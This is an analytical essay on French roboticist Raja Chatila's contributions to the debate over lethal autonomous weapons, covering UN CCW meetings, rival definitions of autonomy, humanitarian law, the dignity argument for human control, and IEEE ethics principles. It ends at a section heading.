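# Raja Chatila on lethal autonomous weapons and human control over the use of force

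## Raja Chatila and the debate over autonomous weapons

Raja Chatila is a French roboticist and professor emeritus at Sorbonne Université in Paris. Since 2014 he has taken part in the international debate over lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. He spoke at the first United Nations expert meeting on LAWS, co-wrote two articles about them in 2018, and chaired an engineering association's ethics programme that drew up principles for them. In one of the articles, he and three colleagues argue against handing the decision to kill to an algorithm. Most of this record consists of co-authored texts, committee documents and other people's notes, so identifying Chatila's own views depends partly on establishing who wrote what.

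### From robot navigation to ethics committees

Chatila researches robots that navigate on their own. His staff page at the Institute of Intelligent Systems and Robotics (ISIR) in Paris, *Raja Chatila*, lists work on navigation, motion planning, machine learning and control architectures, the software that connects a robot's sensing to its choice of action. One of his subjects is simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), in which a robot uses its sensor readings to map an unfamiliar place while working out its own position on the map. His projects have included field, aerial and space robots. The page mentions no weapons work, but a weapon that searched an area for targets on its own would need many of the same abilities, and Chatila knows from a career spent building them where they fail.

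Chatila directed LAAS-CNRS, a Toulouse laboratory of the French national research centre (CNRS), from 2007 to 2010, and later directed ISIR. In 2014 and 2015 he was president of the Robotics and Automation Society of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). He later chaired the IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems, which published its recommendations as "Ethically Aligned Design".

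Chatila led the robotics working group of CERNA, a French commission on research ethics in the digital sciences, according to CNRS News' biographical note *Raja Chatila and Catherine Tessier*. He later joined France's national pilot committee for digital ethics (CNPEN) and the European Commission's high-level expert group on AI. In *On the Ethics of Research in Robotics*, a set of slides for a workshop in Vienna, Chatila (2015) presented CERNA's position at the time that new ethical norms would be futile, because they might soon prove inadequate, and that it was better to equip scientists to make ethics part of their research. Three years later, he co-signed a call for roboticists to establish norms for weapons. The two positions are compatible because CERNA was writing about robotics in general, but the later call goes much further.

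### The terms of the debate

States have never agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon. A common starting point is the 2013 description by Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, of weapons that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention". Righetti, Pham and colleagues (2018) quote that phrase in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a magazine column that Chatila co-signed, and then narrow the question to a weapon's critical functions, which they take to be acquiring a target and deciding to kill. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had listed four such functions at an expert meeting in March 2014: acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. On either list, a drone that picks its own target and fires is at the centre of the dispute, while one that only holds its own course as an officer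 picks the target and fires is outside it.

Autonomy changes what the person launching a weapon knows beforehand. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) describes an autonomous weapon as triggered by its surroundings. When activating it, the user does not know which specific target it will hit, or exactly when and where.

That gap in knowledge matters because of international humanitarian law, the law that limits how armies fight. Three of its rules come up constantly:

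- *Distinction* obliges attackers to tell combatants from civilians at all times. A gunner may fire on a tank, but not on the farmer driving a tractor through the next field.
- *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the direct military advantage. An army may not flatten a crowded apartment block to kill one sentry on the roof.
- *Precaution* requires all feasible steps to spare civilians. A commander who can just as well bomb an arms factory at night, after the workers have gone home, should not bomb it at noon.

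Chatila's two articles state these rules somewhat differently. Righetti and colleagues define precaution as a duty towards civilians under a party's own control. This covers only the defender's duties; the attacker also has duties, such as checking the target and calling off a strike that turns out to be unlawful. In *A Guide to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Chatila and Tessier list humanity, meaning the avoidance of unnecessary suffering, instead of precaution. They also describe proportionality as means proportionate to the effect sought, which is looser than the legal test because it does not mention civilians. Engineers wrote both articles for general or technical readers, and neither is a reliable source for the details of the law.

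The last term, meaningful human control, came from the British campaign organisation Article 36, which introduced it in 2013, at first as control "over individual attacks". It means that people keep real, informed control over the use of force rather than a nominal place in the procedure. An operator who has two seconds to approve a target on a screen, with no other information, would hardly have such control. The phrase caught on quickly. Article 36's *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW* quotes the chair's draft report on the first UN expert meeting, according to which many speakers thought the notion could be useful and others wanted to study it further.

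Part of the appeal of "meaningful human control" was surely that it left so much open. The United States preferred "appropriate" levels of human judgment, and other governments used other adjectives. Boulanin and colleagues read all these variants as expressing the same wish to keep a human element in the use of force, and they see the real disagreement as being over how and when people should exercise control. The English version of Chatila and Tessier's guide uses "significant human control", which is probably a translation of the usual French phrase, *contrôle humain significatif*, rather than a sign of a different view.

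### How the United Nations talks began

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 UN treaty under which states ban or restrict weapons that cause combatants unnecessary suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. It had 125 states parties when Righetti and colleagues wrote. In 1995 its members used it to ban blinding lasers pre-emptively, a precedent that opponents of autonomous weapons often cite. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

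The issue of autonomous weapons reached the CCW through human rights organisations and the UN Human Rights Council. Human Rights Watch published a long report against the weapons in November 2012, the same month that the US Department of Defense issued the first national policy on autonomy in weapons. Heyns presented his report to the UN Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013. Twenty states responded, and several, including France and the United States, asked for the CCW to deal with the matter. The fullest account of what followed is Wareham (2014), in *Report on Activities*. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a pre-emptive ban. She counted 44 states that spoke publicly on the subject for the first time during 2013.

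France did much to bring about international talks on autonomous weapons. Its ambassador, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, proposed in October 2013 that a disarmament forum take up the question. On 15 November the CCW's members agreed to hold a four-day informal meeting of experts the following May. Simon-Michel chaired the meeting, and representatives of 86 governments attended. Because it was informal, outside specialists gave talks, delegates responded, and the chair then wrote a report on his own responsibility that committed no government to anything.

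Two more informal meetings followed in 2015 and 2016, both under the German ambassador Michael Biontino, according to the *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW* kept by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The talks became formal at a review conference in Geneva, which the United Nations' *Final report* (2017) dates to 12 to 16 December 2016. There the member states set up an open-ended Group of Governmental Experts, meaning one in which any member state can take part. The group had a stronger mandate than the informal meetings, since its members were to explore and agree on possible recommendations. It first met in 2017, for five days.

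### What Chatila has said, and whose words they are

Chatila spoke on the first afternoon of the first informal meeting, 13 May 2014. The CCW (2014) agenda listed two questions for that session: how autonomy differs from automaticity, and what levels of autonomy and predictability exist in robotics. His talk, "The concept of autonomy", comes first among the technical presentations in *Statements to the 2014 CCW Meeting of Experts*, an archive kept by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. The organisers probably wanted him because roboticists deal with such questions every day, he was that year's president of the leading robotics society, and France was in the chair. A second CNRS roboticist, Jean-Paul Laumond, spoke the next morning. The agenda lists Chatila under the CNRS, not the IEEE, so there is no ground for treating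 the talk as the society's position.

This is the only item in the record that is Chatila's alone, and its wording is second-hand. Wareham compiled her account from notes that she, a colleague, two law students and the Reaching Critical Will team took in the room. Her account gives Chatila one paragraph with three brief quotations, which is enough to establish that he called autonomy a "relative notion" and doubted that machines would soon cope with complex, changing situations. The note-takers belonged to a campaign for a ban and had every reason to record an eminent roboticist's support for one, but they attribute none to him. This is weak evidence because the summary is so brief, but it suggests that he kept to the technical question.

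The IEEE Global Initiative, which Chatila chaired, came next. By 2017 its "Ethically Aligned Design" had reached a second version and contained principles for autonomous weapons, which Chatila and Tessier later summarised in an article as foreseeability, traceability and clear identification of human responsibility. A committee wrote the weapons chapter. As chair, Chatila is answerable in a general way for its publication, but he did not necessarily agree with every sentence. The article is better evidence of his own view, because he and Tessier picked out those three principles and signed it.

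The column by Ludovic Righetti, Quang-Cuong Pham, Raj Madhavan and Raja Chatila appeared in *IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine* on 12 March 2018. It opened a series of opinion pieces from the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's ethics committee, which Madhavan chaired. Most of the column reviews a debate among other people, so not every worry it reports should be attributed to Chatila. In a few places, however, the four write "we argue", which commits each of them to the claim. In one such passage, they object to letting an algorithm decide to kill, on grounds of human dignity. The column is the strongest evidence that Chatila holds that view, though it is unknown who drafted the passage or whether he would have put it differently on his own.

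The guide he wrote with Catherine Tessier, a researcher at the French aerospace research centre ONERA, has only two authors, so it reflects his own views more closely. It is also more reserved. The two mostly pose questions about whether a machine may decide to eliminate a person, and they spend much of the guide on vocabulary, objecting to "killer robot" and even to "autonomous". According to CNRS News, Tessier was a member of the IEEE initiative's weapons working group, so the guide and the committee's chapter are not independent of each other. The guide ran as an opinion piece, with a note that its views were not necessarily those of the CNRS. The *Killer Robot* topic page on CNRS News dates it "04.09.2018", which could mean 4 September (in the French order) or 9 April (in the American one). Either way, it came out after the column.

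After 2018 there are signs of Chatila's involvement in the debate but no text by him. On 17 and 18 June 2019 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC held a workshop in Stockholm on human control over autonomous weapons. In their report, Boulanin and colleagues thank 29 speakers and participants, including Chatila and Righetti. According to the preface, the conclusions do not necessarily reflect the participants' views, so the report can help explain what human control involves but is not evidence of what Chatila thinks about it.

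Chatila also appeared before a French parliamentary fact-finding mission on autonomous weapons, which the National Assembly's defence committee set up in November 2019. Its two rapporteurs held about thirty hearings. *Rapport d'information sur les systèmes d'armes létaux autonomes* (de Ganay and Gouttefarde, 2020), filed on 22 July 2020, lists him among the people heard in person, as a professor of robotics, artificial intelligence and ethics. The entry gives neither a date for the hearing nor a summary of it. The rapporteurs preferred an effective set of rules to a preventive ban, but they also heard generals, arms manufacturers, diplomats and the Red Cross, and no evidence links their conclusion to Chatila's advice.

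There is no known later statement by him on weapons in English or French. The publication list on his ISIR page, which runs to August 2026, covers the alignment of language models with human values, artificial consciousness, and how machines might learn moral contexts, but none of its titles mentions weapons. The closest is a 2022 book chapter in French on algorithmic calculation and human responsibility. However, the list also omits both of the 2018 articles, so it is weak evidence that he wrote nothing more on the subject. His last known statement on it is in the 2018 guide with Tessier, and his last known involvement is the parliamentary hearing.

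## What makes a weapon autonomous

### The four capacities in Chatila's 2014 talk

According to Wareham, Chatila's talk to the first UN expert meeting, "The concept of autonomy", broke autonomy down into four capacities: collecting data through sensors, interpreting the data, making a decision and carrying out an action. A robot vacuum cleaner has simple versions of all four. Its bumper detects a collision, its software treats the object as an obstacle and picks a new direction, and its wheels turn. Chatila added that engineers can develop each capacity to a different degree of complexity. A guided missile may steer very accurately towards an object but have almost no ability to interpret what the object is.

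Chatila described autonomy as the capacity to "decide and act without the assistance of another agent", and concluded that it is a "relative notion". Wareham did not record his reasoning, but it was probably that whether a machine needs help depends on what it has to do and where. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, can manage a flat floor without help but not a staircase. Boulanin and Grip, in *Humanitarian arms control*, quote a similar point from the chair's report on the meeting, in which unnamed experts, possibly including Chatila, linked the level of autonomy to the environment, the function, the complexity of the task and human involvement.

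The "other agent" can be a person or a machine. De Ganay and Gouttefarde, the French rapporteurs of 2020, say so explicitly in a nearly identical definition, taken from a book on NASA spacecraft. This makes the definition awkward for weapons policy, because the diplomats in Geneva were worried specifically about the absence of people. A missile that receives target data from a radar aircraft has assistance, and so counts as less autonomous, even if no person takes part in the attack.

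The next speaker, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, objected to talk of machines making "decisions". He warned delegates not to anthropomorphise machines, which in his view only respond to inputs from their environment. The US delegation agreed, saying that people set the criteria and the machine matches what it detects against them.

Part of this disagreement is about the word "decision". Roboticists commonly say that software makes a decision when it picks one action out of several, without implying that it has a mind. Chatila and Tessier later objected to the term "killer robot" because it suggests that a machine can intend to kill. But there is also a substantive disagreement about who chooses to strike. The American description fits a missile with a list of enemy radars in its memory, because people drew up the list. It fits a machine-learning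 system less well, because developers choose the training examples and the goal, but nobody writes down the criteria that the trained system ends up using.

### Which functions does the software perform?

In their 2018 guide, Chatila and Tessier objected to the word "autonomous" because it has several meanings. An "autonomous weapon" can mean a machine that reacts to predefined signals, one that steers itself to a target it recognises, or one that searches an area for a kind of target. CNAS (2014) had already observed that "autonomous robot" could bring to mind anything from a household Roomba to the Terminator. De Ganay and Gouttefarde note that the French programme behind the Storm Shadow cruise missile had "autonomous" in its name in the 1990s, although the missile is a fairly classic automated weapon.

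Chatila and Tessier would rather ask which functions engineers have assigned, or could assign, to software, within what limits, and how the machine shares authority with a human operator. For example, a patrol drone might fly itself inside a marked zone but fire only with an operator's permission. A second drone with the same airframe, sensors and zone might fire unless the operator objected within ten seconds. The two drones differ only in how they share authority with the operator, and calling both "autonomous" would hide that difference.

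This function-by-function analysis is probably common ground among engineers and military planners, and Chatila and Tessier explained it to a general audience. SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), which they recommend to their readers, has separate sections on autonomy for mobility, targeting, intelligence and other functions. French military doctrine, according to de Ganay and Gouttefarde, also rates each function of a weapon separately, from navigation to the decision to fire, and one French joint-forces document advises against the phrase "autonomous system".

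Chatila and Tessier's examples range from harmless to contested. An autopilot compares an aircraft's course and height with the values the pilot has set and corrects any difference. They consider it uncritical because such functions have long been automatic without causing much concern.

A missile that recognises its target raises more serious questions. Its software compares signals from radar, radio or cameras with stored models of targets, called signatures. This works for large, easily identified objects such as tanks, radars and missile batteries, and a person supervises the attack. But the software does not assess what surrounds the object, so it matches a tank beside a school bus just as it would a tank in an empty field.

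A device that searches an area for a type of target may use the same matching software as a missile launched at a chosen tank, but nobody has picked out the particular object it will hit. The operator who launches the missile has some idea of what is near the tank. Sending a device to search twenty square kilometres for tanks requires the operator to make one judgement in advance about every tank it might find, and about everything near those tanks for as long as the search lasts.

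The hardest of their cases is a machine meant to attack combatants but spare the wounded. A soldier who is fighting and one who is out of action wear the same uniform and may be lying in the same ditch, each with a rifle beside him. They differ in what they are able and trying to do, which a stored image of a soldier doesn't capture. According to Chatila and Tessier, the machine would need a formal, mathematical description of the possible states of its surroundings, the relevant factors and the actions open to it. It would then have to work out from its sensors which state it was in and check each possible action against the law of war. Signature-matching software does none of this. It returns only a match or no match, and has no variable for a raised hand or a medic kneeling nearby.

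Someone has to write that description beforehand, even though, in Chatila and Tessier's words, "there is no such thing as a typical situation". Suppose the designers never thought of a soldier who drops his rifle to drag a friend to cover. The machine would have no state for him and might well classify him under the closest one it had, perhaps "combatant, moving".

Modern systems learn from many thousands of labelled images and need no handwritten description, which is a fair objection to the guide's wording but a weaker one to its argument. A trained classifier still depends on the distinctions in its examples, and after recognising a person, the system must also estimate what a shot would do, and to whom. Suchman (2016), in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, came to a similar position from anthropology. She told the third CCW expert meeting that autonomy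 could be lawful only if the person or machine acting had situational awareness.

### Automated and autonomous weapons

In a 2018 magazine column, Righetti, Chatila and their colleagues distinguish automated from autonomous weapons by how predictable they are. They call a weapon automated if well-defined events trigger a fixed response, and autonomous if an algorithm makes decisions that are difficult to predict. They say policymakers need this distinction, but acknowledge that roboticists rarely draw it and that nobody has agreed on the definition. A speaker at the ICRC's meeting in March 2014 had drawn a similar line between systems that follow rules and systems that use probabilistic reasoning, but he expected future military systems to combine the two.

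The column then applies the distinction to landmines. An anti-personnel mine goes off whenever enough pressure is applied, so it attacks people with no human involvement. Righetti and colleagues argue that it is still not an autonomous weapon because it cannot discriminate, the Ottawa Treaty already bans it, its scope of action is limited and, most importantly, no algorithm in it acquires a target or decides to kill.

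A soldier who buries a mine knows what will happen when someone steps on it, but not whether the victim will be an enemy soldier next week or a child in ten years. Similarly, Chatila and Tessier remark that machines that behave predictably on their own may act in unforeseeable ways in a swarm. Predictability therefore depends on the surroundings as well as on the program, much as autonomy did in Chatila's 2014 talk.

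Missile defence raises a different difficulty. Righetti and colleagues accept that Iron Dome, which Israel uses against rockets, and the American THAAD system, which intercepts ballistic missiles, already select and attack targets autonomously. They consider these systems "not necessarily an issue" because they respond to incoming missiles and do not go out to target people. That is a sensible reason to worry less about them, but it concerns what the weapon shoots at and why, not whether it is automated or autonomous. The column in effect uses several tests, and a treaty drafter would have to decide which of them counts.

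### Rival definitions, tried on one weapon

States and experts have proposed definitions that differ in what they require of the machine. The ICRC's is among the broadest, covering any weapon that independently selects and attacks targets. France took a narrower view at the 2014 expert meeting. It considered a formal definition premature, but said autonomy implied a lack of human supervision, unpredictable actions and the capacity to adapt to a changing environment. It also excluded existing automated and remotely controlled systems.

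De Ganay and Gouttefarde went further in 2020, writing that autonomy, going by the word's Greek roots, would mean a system's capacity to assign itself its own mission. Hardly any weapon can do that. The political scientist Heather Roff coded weapons by capability and grouped the results into self-mobility, self-direction (which includes identifying targets) and self-determination (which includes setting goals). According to the Future of Life Institute's *Problem Defining Autonomous Weapons*, most "smart" weapons scored high on the first two, and few if any had the third.

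The latest French attempt at a definition comes from the deputy Pierre Pribetich, who wrote a report supporting a treaty for the National Assembly's European affairs committee. *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires européennes* (Pribetich, 2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that engages a target without any human assessment of the situation at the relevant moment, is unpredictable because it analyses its environment in real time, and prevents investigators from tracing the decision.

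The choice of definition matters for loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target and then dive on it. At the ICRC's meeting, a speaker described versions that search a specified area for radar installations and attack them with no further human intervention. Suppose one of these recognises a radar by matching its emissions against a stored signature, and nobody can call it back after launch.

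| Definition | What it requires | Does it cover the radar hunter? |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC, 2014 | Independent selection and attack of targets | Yes |
| US policy, 2012 | Selection and engagement without further human intervention | Yes |
| France, 2014 | No supervision, unpredictable action, adaptation to change | Probably not |
| Righetti and colleagues, 2018 | Algorithmic decisions that are hard to predict | Arguable |
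| De Ganay and Gouttefarde, 2020 | A system that assigns its own mission | No |
| Pribetich, 2026 | No human assessment at the time, unpredictability, untraceable decision | Probably not |

Even the cases that seem clear are open to question. US policy classifies a homing munition as only semi-autonomous if it flies to a chosen location and searches there for tanks, because a person selected that group of targets. The radar hunter seems to differ from it mainly in how widely and how long it searches. De Ganay and Gouttefarde also endorse a six-level scale by the researcher Thierry Berthier. The top level is a system that fires on targets it has selected and that no supervisor can switch off. A munition that cannot be recalled comes close to that description, yet the two rapporteurs concluded that autonomous weapons did not exist.

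The word "lethal" complicates the definition further. Boulanin and Grip report that France liked the word in 2014 because it helped to separate human targets from other targets. The ICRC replied that lethality depends on how people use a weapon and how vulnerable the victim is. The radar hunter supports this point, since it targets equipment but may kill the crew.

These choices of definition reflect political interests. De Ganay and Gouttefarde observe that the major military powers, including France, prefer narrow definitions and that campaigners prefer broad ones. They overstate how broad the campaigners' definitions are by suggesting that they include remotely piloted drones. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, as quoted by Righetti and colleagues, demands a ban on "fully autonomous weapons". But states have a clear incentive to prefer narrow definitions, because a rule that applied only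 to machines that set their own missions would require a government to give up almost nothing it owns.

The CCW's experts have had a draft, known as the rolling text, since 12 May 2025. Pribetich considers it a substantial basis for discussing prohibitions and rules, but in June 2026 he still counted the definition of autonomous weapons among the main points of disagreement. He also doubts that a technical threshold would work, because states could build weapons just below it and keep the means to switch to greater autonomy once a war began. He would therefore judge a weapon by whether human control over it is real and identifiable. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, likewise see the idea of control as a way around a "recalcitrant definitional problem".

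### How far autonomous targeting has come

Chatila told the 2014 meeting that complex tasks in dynamic situations required a real-time understanding that was "not achievable in the near future". This was the mainstream view. The ICRC reported from its own meeting that spring that existing autonomous robots could operate only in simple environments.

A speaker at the ICRC meeting said that developers could already make a weapon with full autonomy in selecting and attacking targets, if its users accepted a high rate of failures and accidents. Armed forces also had weapons that found their own targets, and relied on simple surroundings to make them work. They used them mostly against objects, at sea or away from populated areas, and often from fixed positions. Speed and direction can be enough to identify a missile where almost nothing else moves fast towards a ship. SIPRI's 2017 survey covered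 air defences, active protection systems (which shoot down projectiles aimed at a vehicle), robotic sentry guns, guided munitions and loitering weapons.

Since then, more of a weapon's functions have become autonomous. In 2018 Righetti and colleagues wrote that, apart from missile defence and mines, no one had yet deployed systems that could acquire a target and decide to kill, but that such systems were not technologically out of reach. Two years later, Berthier told the French rapporteurs that military powers had largely mastered the lower levels of his scale, up to a machine that suggests targets and fires once a supervisor approves. The higher levels existed in research demonstrators. Conn (2025) describes autonomous capabilities, including target identification, as ubiquitous in modern weapons. One reason is jamming. CNAS (2015) had predicted that armed forces would want unmanned vehicles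 that could keep operating after an enemy cut their communications.

In the most recent assessment, Pribetich finds that fully autonomous systems in the strict sense remain limited and that experts still dispute whether any are operational. Software increasingly handles navigation, target identification and adaptation to terrain, but he writes that no AI system can yet reliably reproduce human judgement in complex combat environments. He considers cities especially difficult because fighters there are hard to tell from civilians and the same person may change appearance and behaviour.

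On this evidence, Chatila was right about the period he meant. He gave no date, but twelve years is longer than most people mean by "the near future". It is harder to say how well his judgement describes the weapons of 2026. Pribetich was arguing for a treaty and offers no test results or error rates for weapons in use, so his statement about reliability is an informed opinion, not a measurement. AI is also improving quickly, so a forecast from 2014 is no guide to what targeting software will be able to do in a few years.

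The forecast was about understanding, and an army can field a weapon that lacks it. Pierre Fossier, the scientific director of the French defence company Thales, told Pribetich that building a rudimentary autonomous weapon takes only a cheap drone, some recognition software and a willingness to accept its mistakes. Pribetich adds that even a system with a low error rate can kill many people if it works fast or on a large scale, because people may have no time to correct it.

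## Why the decision to kill should stay with people, and what control requires

In their 2018 column, Righetti and colleagues raise several legal objections to autonomous weapons, mostly as questions, and report fears of an arms race. The legal objections depend largely on how well the weapons work, but their objection based on human dignity would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake.

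### Could a machine obey the law of war?

Righetti and colleagues doubt that a machine could comply with humanitarian law, because applying the law depends heavily on context. They ask how an algorithm could balance civilian deaths against military advantage. Suppose a mortar team sets up on the roof of a bakery while twenty people queue outside. Software might estimate that a strike would kill six of them, but whether six deaths are excessive depends on what the mortar is doing, for example whether it is shelling a field hospital or standing idle.

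A programmer could tell the machine how many civilian deaths to accept for each mortar destroyed. A person would then have made the value judgement months earlier, knowing nothing about the bakery. Boulanin and colleagues hold that nobody can express the relation between such dissimilar values in numbers. At the 2014 UN meeting, according to Wareham, the roboticist Noel Sharkey likewise said that proportionality needs an experienced commander's judgement. Two lawyers on a later panel disagreed. Marco Sassòli expected that computers would one day tell civilians from combatants, and thought autonomous weapons would be better at evaluating military advantage and civilian risk. Matthew Waxman doubted that the law requires anything inherent in human judgement.

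Better technology could reduce the worry about distinction, since engineers can test and improve how well software recognises people and objects. It would help less with proportionality. A good enough machine could comply if the law only requires a result that a reasonable commander would accept. But Boulanin and colleagues report that many experts think the law requires a person to do the weighing, in which case no machine could comply.

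Predictability is a separate problem. Righetti and colleagues point out that a learning system's behaviour depends on its training data and its surroundings, so its designers can seldom foresee every outcome. The first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a legal review of every new weapon, and for this reason they expect a meaningful review to be "difficult, if not impossible, in the near future". A reviewer can learn most of what there is to know about a new shell by firing it a thousand times on a range, but tests of a trained classifier cover only the streets, weather and clothing that the testers thought of.

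Boulanin and colleagues note that even a weapon that follows simple fixed rules can have unpredictable effects, because civilians may move next to the target after launch. More testing can help a commander predict the machine's behaviour, but not whether a bus will be near the target twenty minutes later. Israel told the 2014 meeting that autonomous weapons might be more predictable than people because they have no emotions. That is a reasonable point about how a machine reacts to a given input, since a frightened conscript can act unpredictably, but it does not address changes around the target.

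The column's last legal concern is accountability, meaning whether investigators can trace what failed when a weapon kills the wrong people, and whom a court can convict. Better records would help investigators trace the failure, but establishing guilt is harder. A commander might launch a weapon that has passed every test, and it might attack a wedding party because of a flaw nobody knew about. Neither he nor the programmer who wrote one part of the software four years earlier intended the deaths or could have foreseen them. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) calls this an accountability gap and finds legal obstacles to holding either of them liable.

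The usual reply is that commanders remain responsible. The US delegation said in 2014 that people decide when and where to deploy a weapon and must do so lawfully. In 2019 the CCW's governmental experts affirmed that accountability cannot pass to machines. These statements establish who must answer for an attack, but not whether a court could convict that person. A court would probably convict a commander who sent a weapon he knew to be erratic into a crowded town, but not one who relied on good test results. The accountability gap may therefore be widest for weapons that usually work. But ordinary missiles also malfunction without anyone going to prison, so the accountability argument needs the premise that a machine's mistaken choice of target is worse than a mechanical failure.

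### Arms races and cheap weapons

Righetti and colleagues report that "many fear" an arms race, but they don't argue for this concern themselves. They say developers could build LAWS rather cheaply from off-the-shelf parts, putting them within reach of terrorist groups. They also worry about fast-acting weapons that are vulnerable to hacking and have little human oversight.

The weapons chapter in the first version of "Ethically Aligned Design" (IEEE, 2016) explains these dangers more fully. An army's firepower would no longer depend on the number of people operating its weapons, so a small group could launch a mass attack. A software update could upset a military balance overnight, and opposing systems could escalate a clash faster than anyone on either side could understand, much as trading programs can crash a stock market in minutes.

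Better technology makes most of these dangers worse. Every army would want a weapon that never mistook a tractor for a tank, and a warlord could use accurate recognition to hunt members of one tribe, as the IEEE committee foresaw. But these arguments are only forecasts of how governments and armed groups will behave. They can justify restricting the weapons, but they do not show that a machine's decision to fire is wrong in itself.

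### The argument from dignity

Righetti and colleagues make their argument from dignity in a single sentence. They hold that people should not let a robot decide to kill, even where the law would permit it, because doing so would damage "our very notion of humanity". They add that one could see this as an affront to human dignity. They do not define dignity, though they cite Christof Heyns, the UN rapporteur.

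Boulanin and colleagues quote Heyns as saying that people become "zeros and ones" in the sights of autonomous weapons. On their account, part of the wrong is reducing a person to data that match a profile. Another part is the loss of discretion. An enemy soldier walking back from a river with a towel round his neck is a lawful target, but a sniper may still let him go, whereas the machine fires when the profile matches. Its programmers could add an exception for a white flag, but it still could not show mercy in cases they had not imagined. Human Rights Watch also holds that the affront would remain even if the machines made no errors.

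The column moves from law to ethics through the Martens Clause, a treaty provision under which the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience" still protect people where no specific rule applies. Its legal force is disputed. At the 2014 meeting, the United States denied that the clause prohibits any weapon, and Waxman said that it adds no requirements. The Red Cross replied that the International Court of Justice had found it an effective way to deal with rapidly changing technology. The moral argument does not depend on the clause, but anyone who wants to derive a legal prohibition from it must first show that it can support one.

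One objection to the argument from dignity is that older weapons also kill people without respect for their dignity. A gunner who fires a shell at map coordinates may never see the people he kills. The natural reply is that somebody chose those coordinates, at that moment, for reasons that others can demand to hear. The argument is therefore more convincing as an objection to the lack of a human decision than to the manner of death. It then also counts against landmines, and against an officer who approves a strike on a phone signal without knowing who is holding the phone. But this makes it a matter of degree, because a commander who shells a whole grid square barely thinks about individuals. The argument identifies something worth protecting, but doesn't show exactly how much thought about individuals a decision to kill requires.

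Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, raises a harder objection. Righetti and colleagues give his side two sentences, saying that a "very few" proponents see LAWS as a moral obligation if they reduce harm, since robots would not kill out of anger. In Geneva in 2014, Arkin called human beings the weakest point in the kill chain. He said that properly developed weapons could save civilians by behaving more ethically than soldiers can. He opposed deploying them until they could comply with the law and supported a moratorium in the meantime.

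Sharkey, who debated him there, answered that decades of research had produced no reliable way for a machine to tell civilians from combatants. He also thought Arkin was picturing one country using the weapons sparingly, when mass proliferation was more likely. Another reply, in the IEEE chapter, is that machines would carry out illegal orders that soldiers might refuse. The lack of emotion that keeps a robot from feeling rage also keeps it from feeling disgust at an order.

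If the technology becomes as good as Arkin hopes, much of Sharkey's reply fails, and the case for human control has to rest more on dignity. If soldiers clearing a town would kill ten civilians by mistake and machines would kill six, anyone who still insists on sending soldiers must explain why four more people should die so that a human can make the decision. The column offers no answer to this. A partial answer is to let the machine advise, for example by warning a soldier that he is aiming at an ambulance, which could save many of the same lives while leaving the decision with him. But this requires enough time and a working communications link, and armies most want autonomy in situations where they have neither.

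Righetti and colleagues also argue that once an algorithm is allowed to make a life-and-death decision, there is in principle no reason to limit algorithms in other fields, such as law enforcement and health care. This is the weakest argument in the column, because societies already allow soldiers in war to do things that police officers may not, such as shooting an enemy who poses no immediate threat. Likewise, a hospital could keep a doctor in charge because patients have a right to question their treatment, even if the army let algorithms decide to kill. The claim is more plausible as a prediction that a military precedent would make civilian limits harder to defend.

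### What the guide and the IEEE ask for

Chatila and Tessier's guide starts with a demand they attribute to several international organisations: a human being should always make the decision to engage a target. They write that this would require the operator to have sufficient and up-to-date information "in all circumstances". Taken literally, that would forbid firing whenever the video link dropped.

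Chatila and Tessier also ask how the information that a machine selects and transmits influences the operator's understanding. An operator who sees a vehicle boxed in red and labelled "launcher, 94%" may decide differently from one who sees the same picture unmarked. Whoever designed the display may therefore make much of the choice. For the same reason, they ask who would define and model the targets, who would specify the algorithms, and how anyone would check that these comply with international agreements and the rules of engagement. They consider this especially important if the software can learn.

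Chatila and Tessier take three principles from the 2017 version of "Ethically Aligned Design". Foreseeability means that people can anticipate what the weapon will do, and traceability means that they can reconstruct what it did. The third is a clear identification of human responsibility. Chatila and Tessier conclude that learning systems should be able to explain their reasoning and decisions to operators, "who remain responsible for their implementation". Reliable explanations are hard to get because software can produce plausible ones that do not reflect what drove its output. Holding operators responsible could also be unfair, because they would answer for choices that other people built into the target model.

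The 2016 chapter is more concrete than the guide, and in places stricter. Its committee wanted logs of who authorised each attack, stored in tamper-proof equipment, and wanted the hardware that enforces human approval built into the weapon's operating hardware so that it would be hard to remove later. A system for use against people had to leave the critical functions to an operator, and a commander had to be "present and situationally aware". The committee called it unethical to develop weapons that are beyond meaningful human control and that engineers expect to be used offensively or to kill people, a stronger position than Chatila and Tessier take in the guide.

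The principles Chatila and Tessier cite come from a draft chapter on weapons that was left out of the 2019 First Edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*. In the acknowledgements, IEEE attributed the omission to "timing reasons" and added that it might publish the chapter in *Ethically Aligned Design* or elsewhere once it had passed review. IEEE gave the same reason for omitting chapters on extended reality and the safety of artificial general intelligence, so the omission alone does not show that it had rejected the weapons principles. The philosopher Peter Asaro chaired the weapons committee, while Chatila co-chaired the committee on research and design methods.

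The 2019 edition keeps some of the missing chapter's substance, as it still calls on governments and industry to identify decisions that they should never delegate to autonomous systems. A separate IEEE white paper offers a framework for determining human responsibility across the life of such systems, especially military ones, but its abstract does not mention the missing chapter.

### A strike with fifteen seconds to decide

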